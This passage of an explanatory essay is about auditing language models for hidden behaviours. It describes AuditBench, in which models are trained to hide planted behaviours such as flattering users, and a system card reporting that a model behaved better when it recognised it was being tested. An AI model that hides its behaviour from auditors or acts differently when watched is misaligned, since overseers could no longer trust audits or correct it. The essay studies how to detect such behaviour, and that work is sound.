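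*AuditBench* (2026) makes a larger comparison, covering 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. The models don't disclose the behaviour when asked directly. An AI agent, rather than a human team, investigates each model with different sets of tools, so researchers can repeat the same audit many times and change only the tools.

The agent did best with black-box tools, especially those in which a second model generated varied prompts for the model under investigation. Tools that read or changed internal activations sometimes helped, but less. Some tools that produced good evidence when researchers tested them alone did not make the agent more successful. The value of internal access therefore depends on whether the investigator can use the evidence it provides, and a more capable agent might benefit more from the same tools.

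How the researchers planted the behaviour also mattered a great deal. It was easier to discover when the model had learned it from synthetic documents than from demonstrations, and harder when the model was better trained not to confess. This could explain some of the difference from the 2025 audit, in which documents had an important role and the teams could search them.

Neither study shows how well the tools would work on a problem that arose by accident. Researchers planted behaviours they could describe, and the recent, narrow training that planted them may leave unusually clear traces in both outputs and activations. An accidental problem could be weaker, or spread over many situations that no single description fits. The auditors also had reason to expect a problem. All 56 models in *AuditBench* have a hidden behaviour, so the success rate doesn't show how often the same agent would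 report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

### Both kinds of evidence in a system card

Developers face the accidental version of this problem whenever they release a model. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, shows how behavioural and mechanistic evidence can work together. In behavioural tests, another model played the user in many invented scenarios and looked for harmful conduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better than earlier models, but it said fairly often that it seemed to be in a test.

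The good results might have depended on the model recognising the tests, and more scenarios of the same kind could not have shown whether they did. The researchers therefore looked for internal representations related to recognising a test, suppressed them, and ran scenarios again. Harmful behaviour became more frequent in some cases.

The researchers used internal evidence to test an assumption behind the behavioural evidence. The result suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested, although suppressing a representation can also disturb a model in other ways. Comparing the effect with that of equally strong changes in random directions helps to separate the two explanations. The final measurement was also behavioural, because the researchers counted what the model did after the intervention.

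### What a failure to find a problem is worth

If a behavioural test finds no failures, it still gives an upper bound on the failure rate, though only for the tested population. A search of the model's internals gives no such bound. If researchers find no feature for deception, the model may have none, or their dictionary of features may have missed it. If disabling a suspicious part doesn't change the output, that is also weak evidence, as the bracket networks showed. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using mechanistic interpretability for safety.

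One way to judge how much weight a clean audit result deserves is to measure how often the same method finds problems that researchers planted. Suppose that 10% of models like this one have a serious hidden problem, and that the audit wrongly flags 5% of models without one. If the audit detects 80% of real problems, a clean result lowers the probability of a problem from 10% to 2.3%. If it detects only 30%, the probability falls only to 7.6%. The measured detection rate applies to a new model only if its problem would be about as easy to find as the planted ones.

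Using both kinds of evidence helps most when they miss different problems. If a behavioural audit misses 40% of hidden problems and an internal audit misses 50%, the two together would miss 20% if their failures were independent, but 40% if the internal audit also missed every problem the behavioural audit missed. Researchers could measure this overlap with *AuditBench* by recording which of the 56 models each set of tools fails on.
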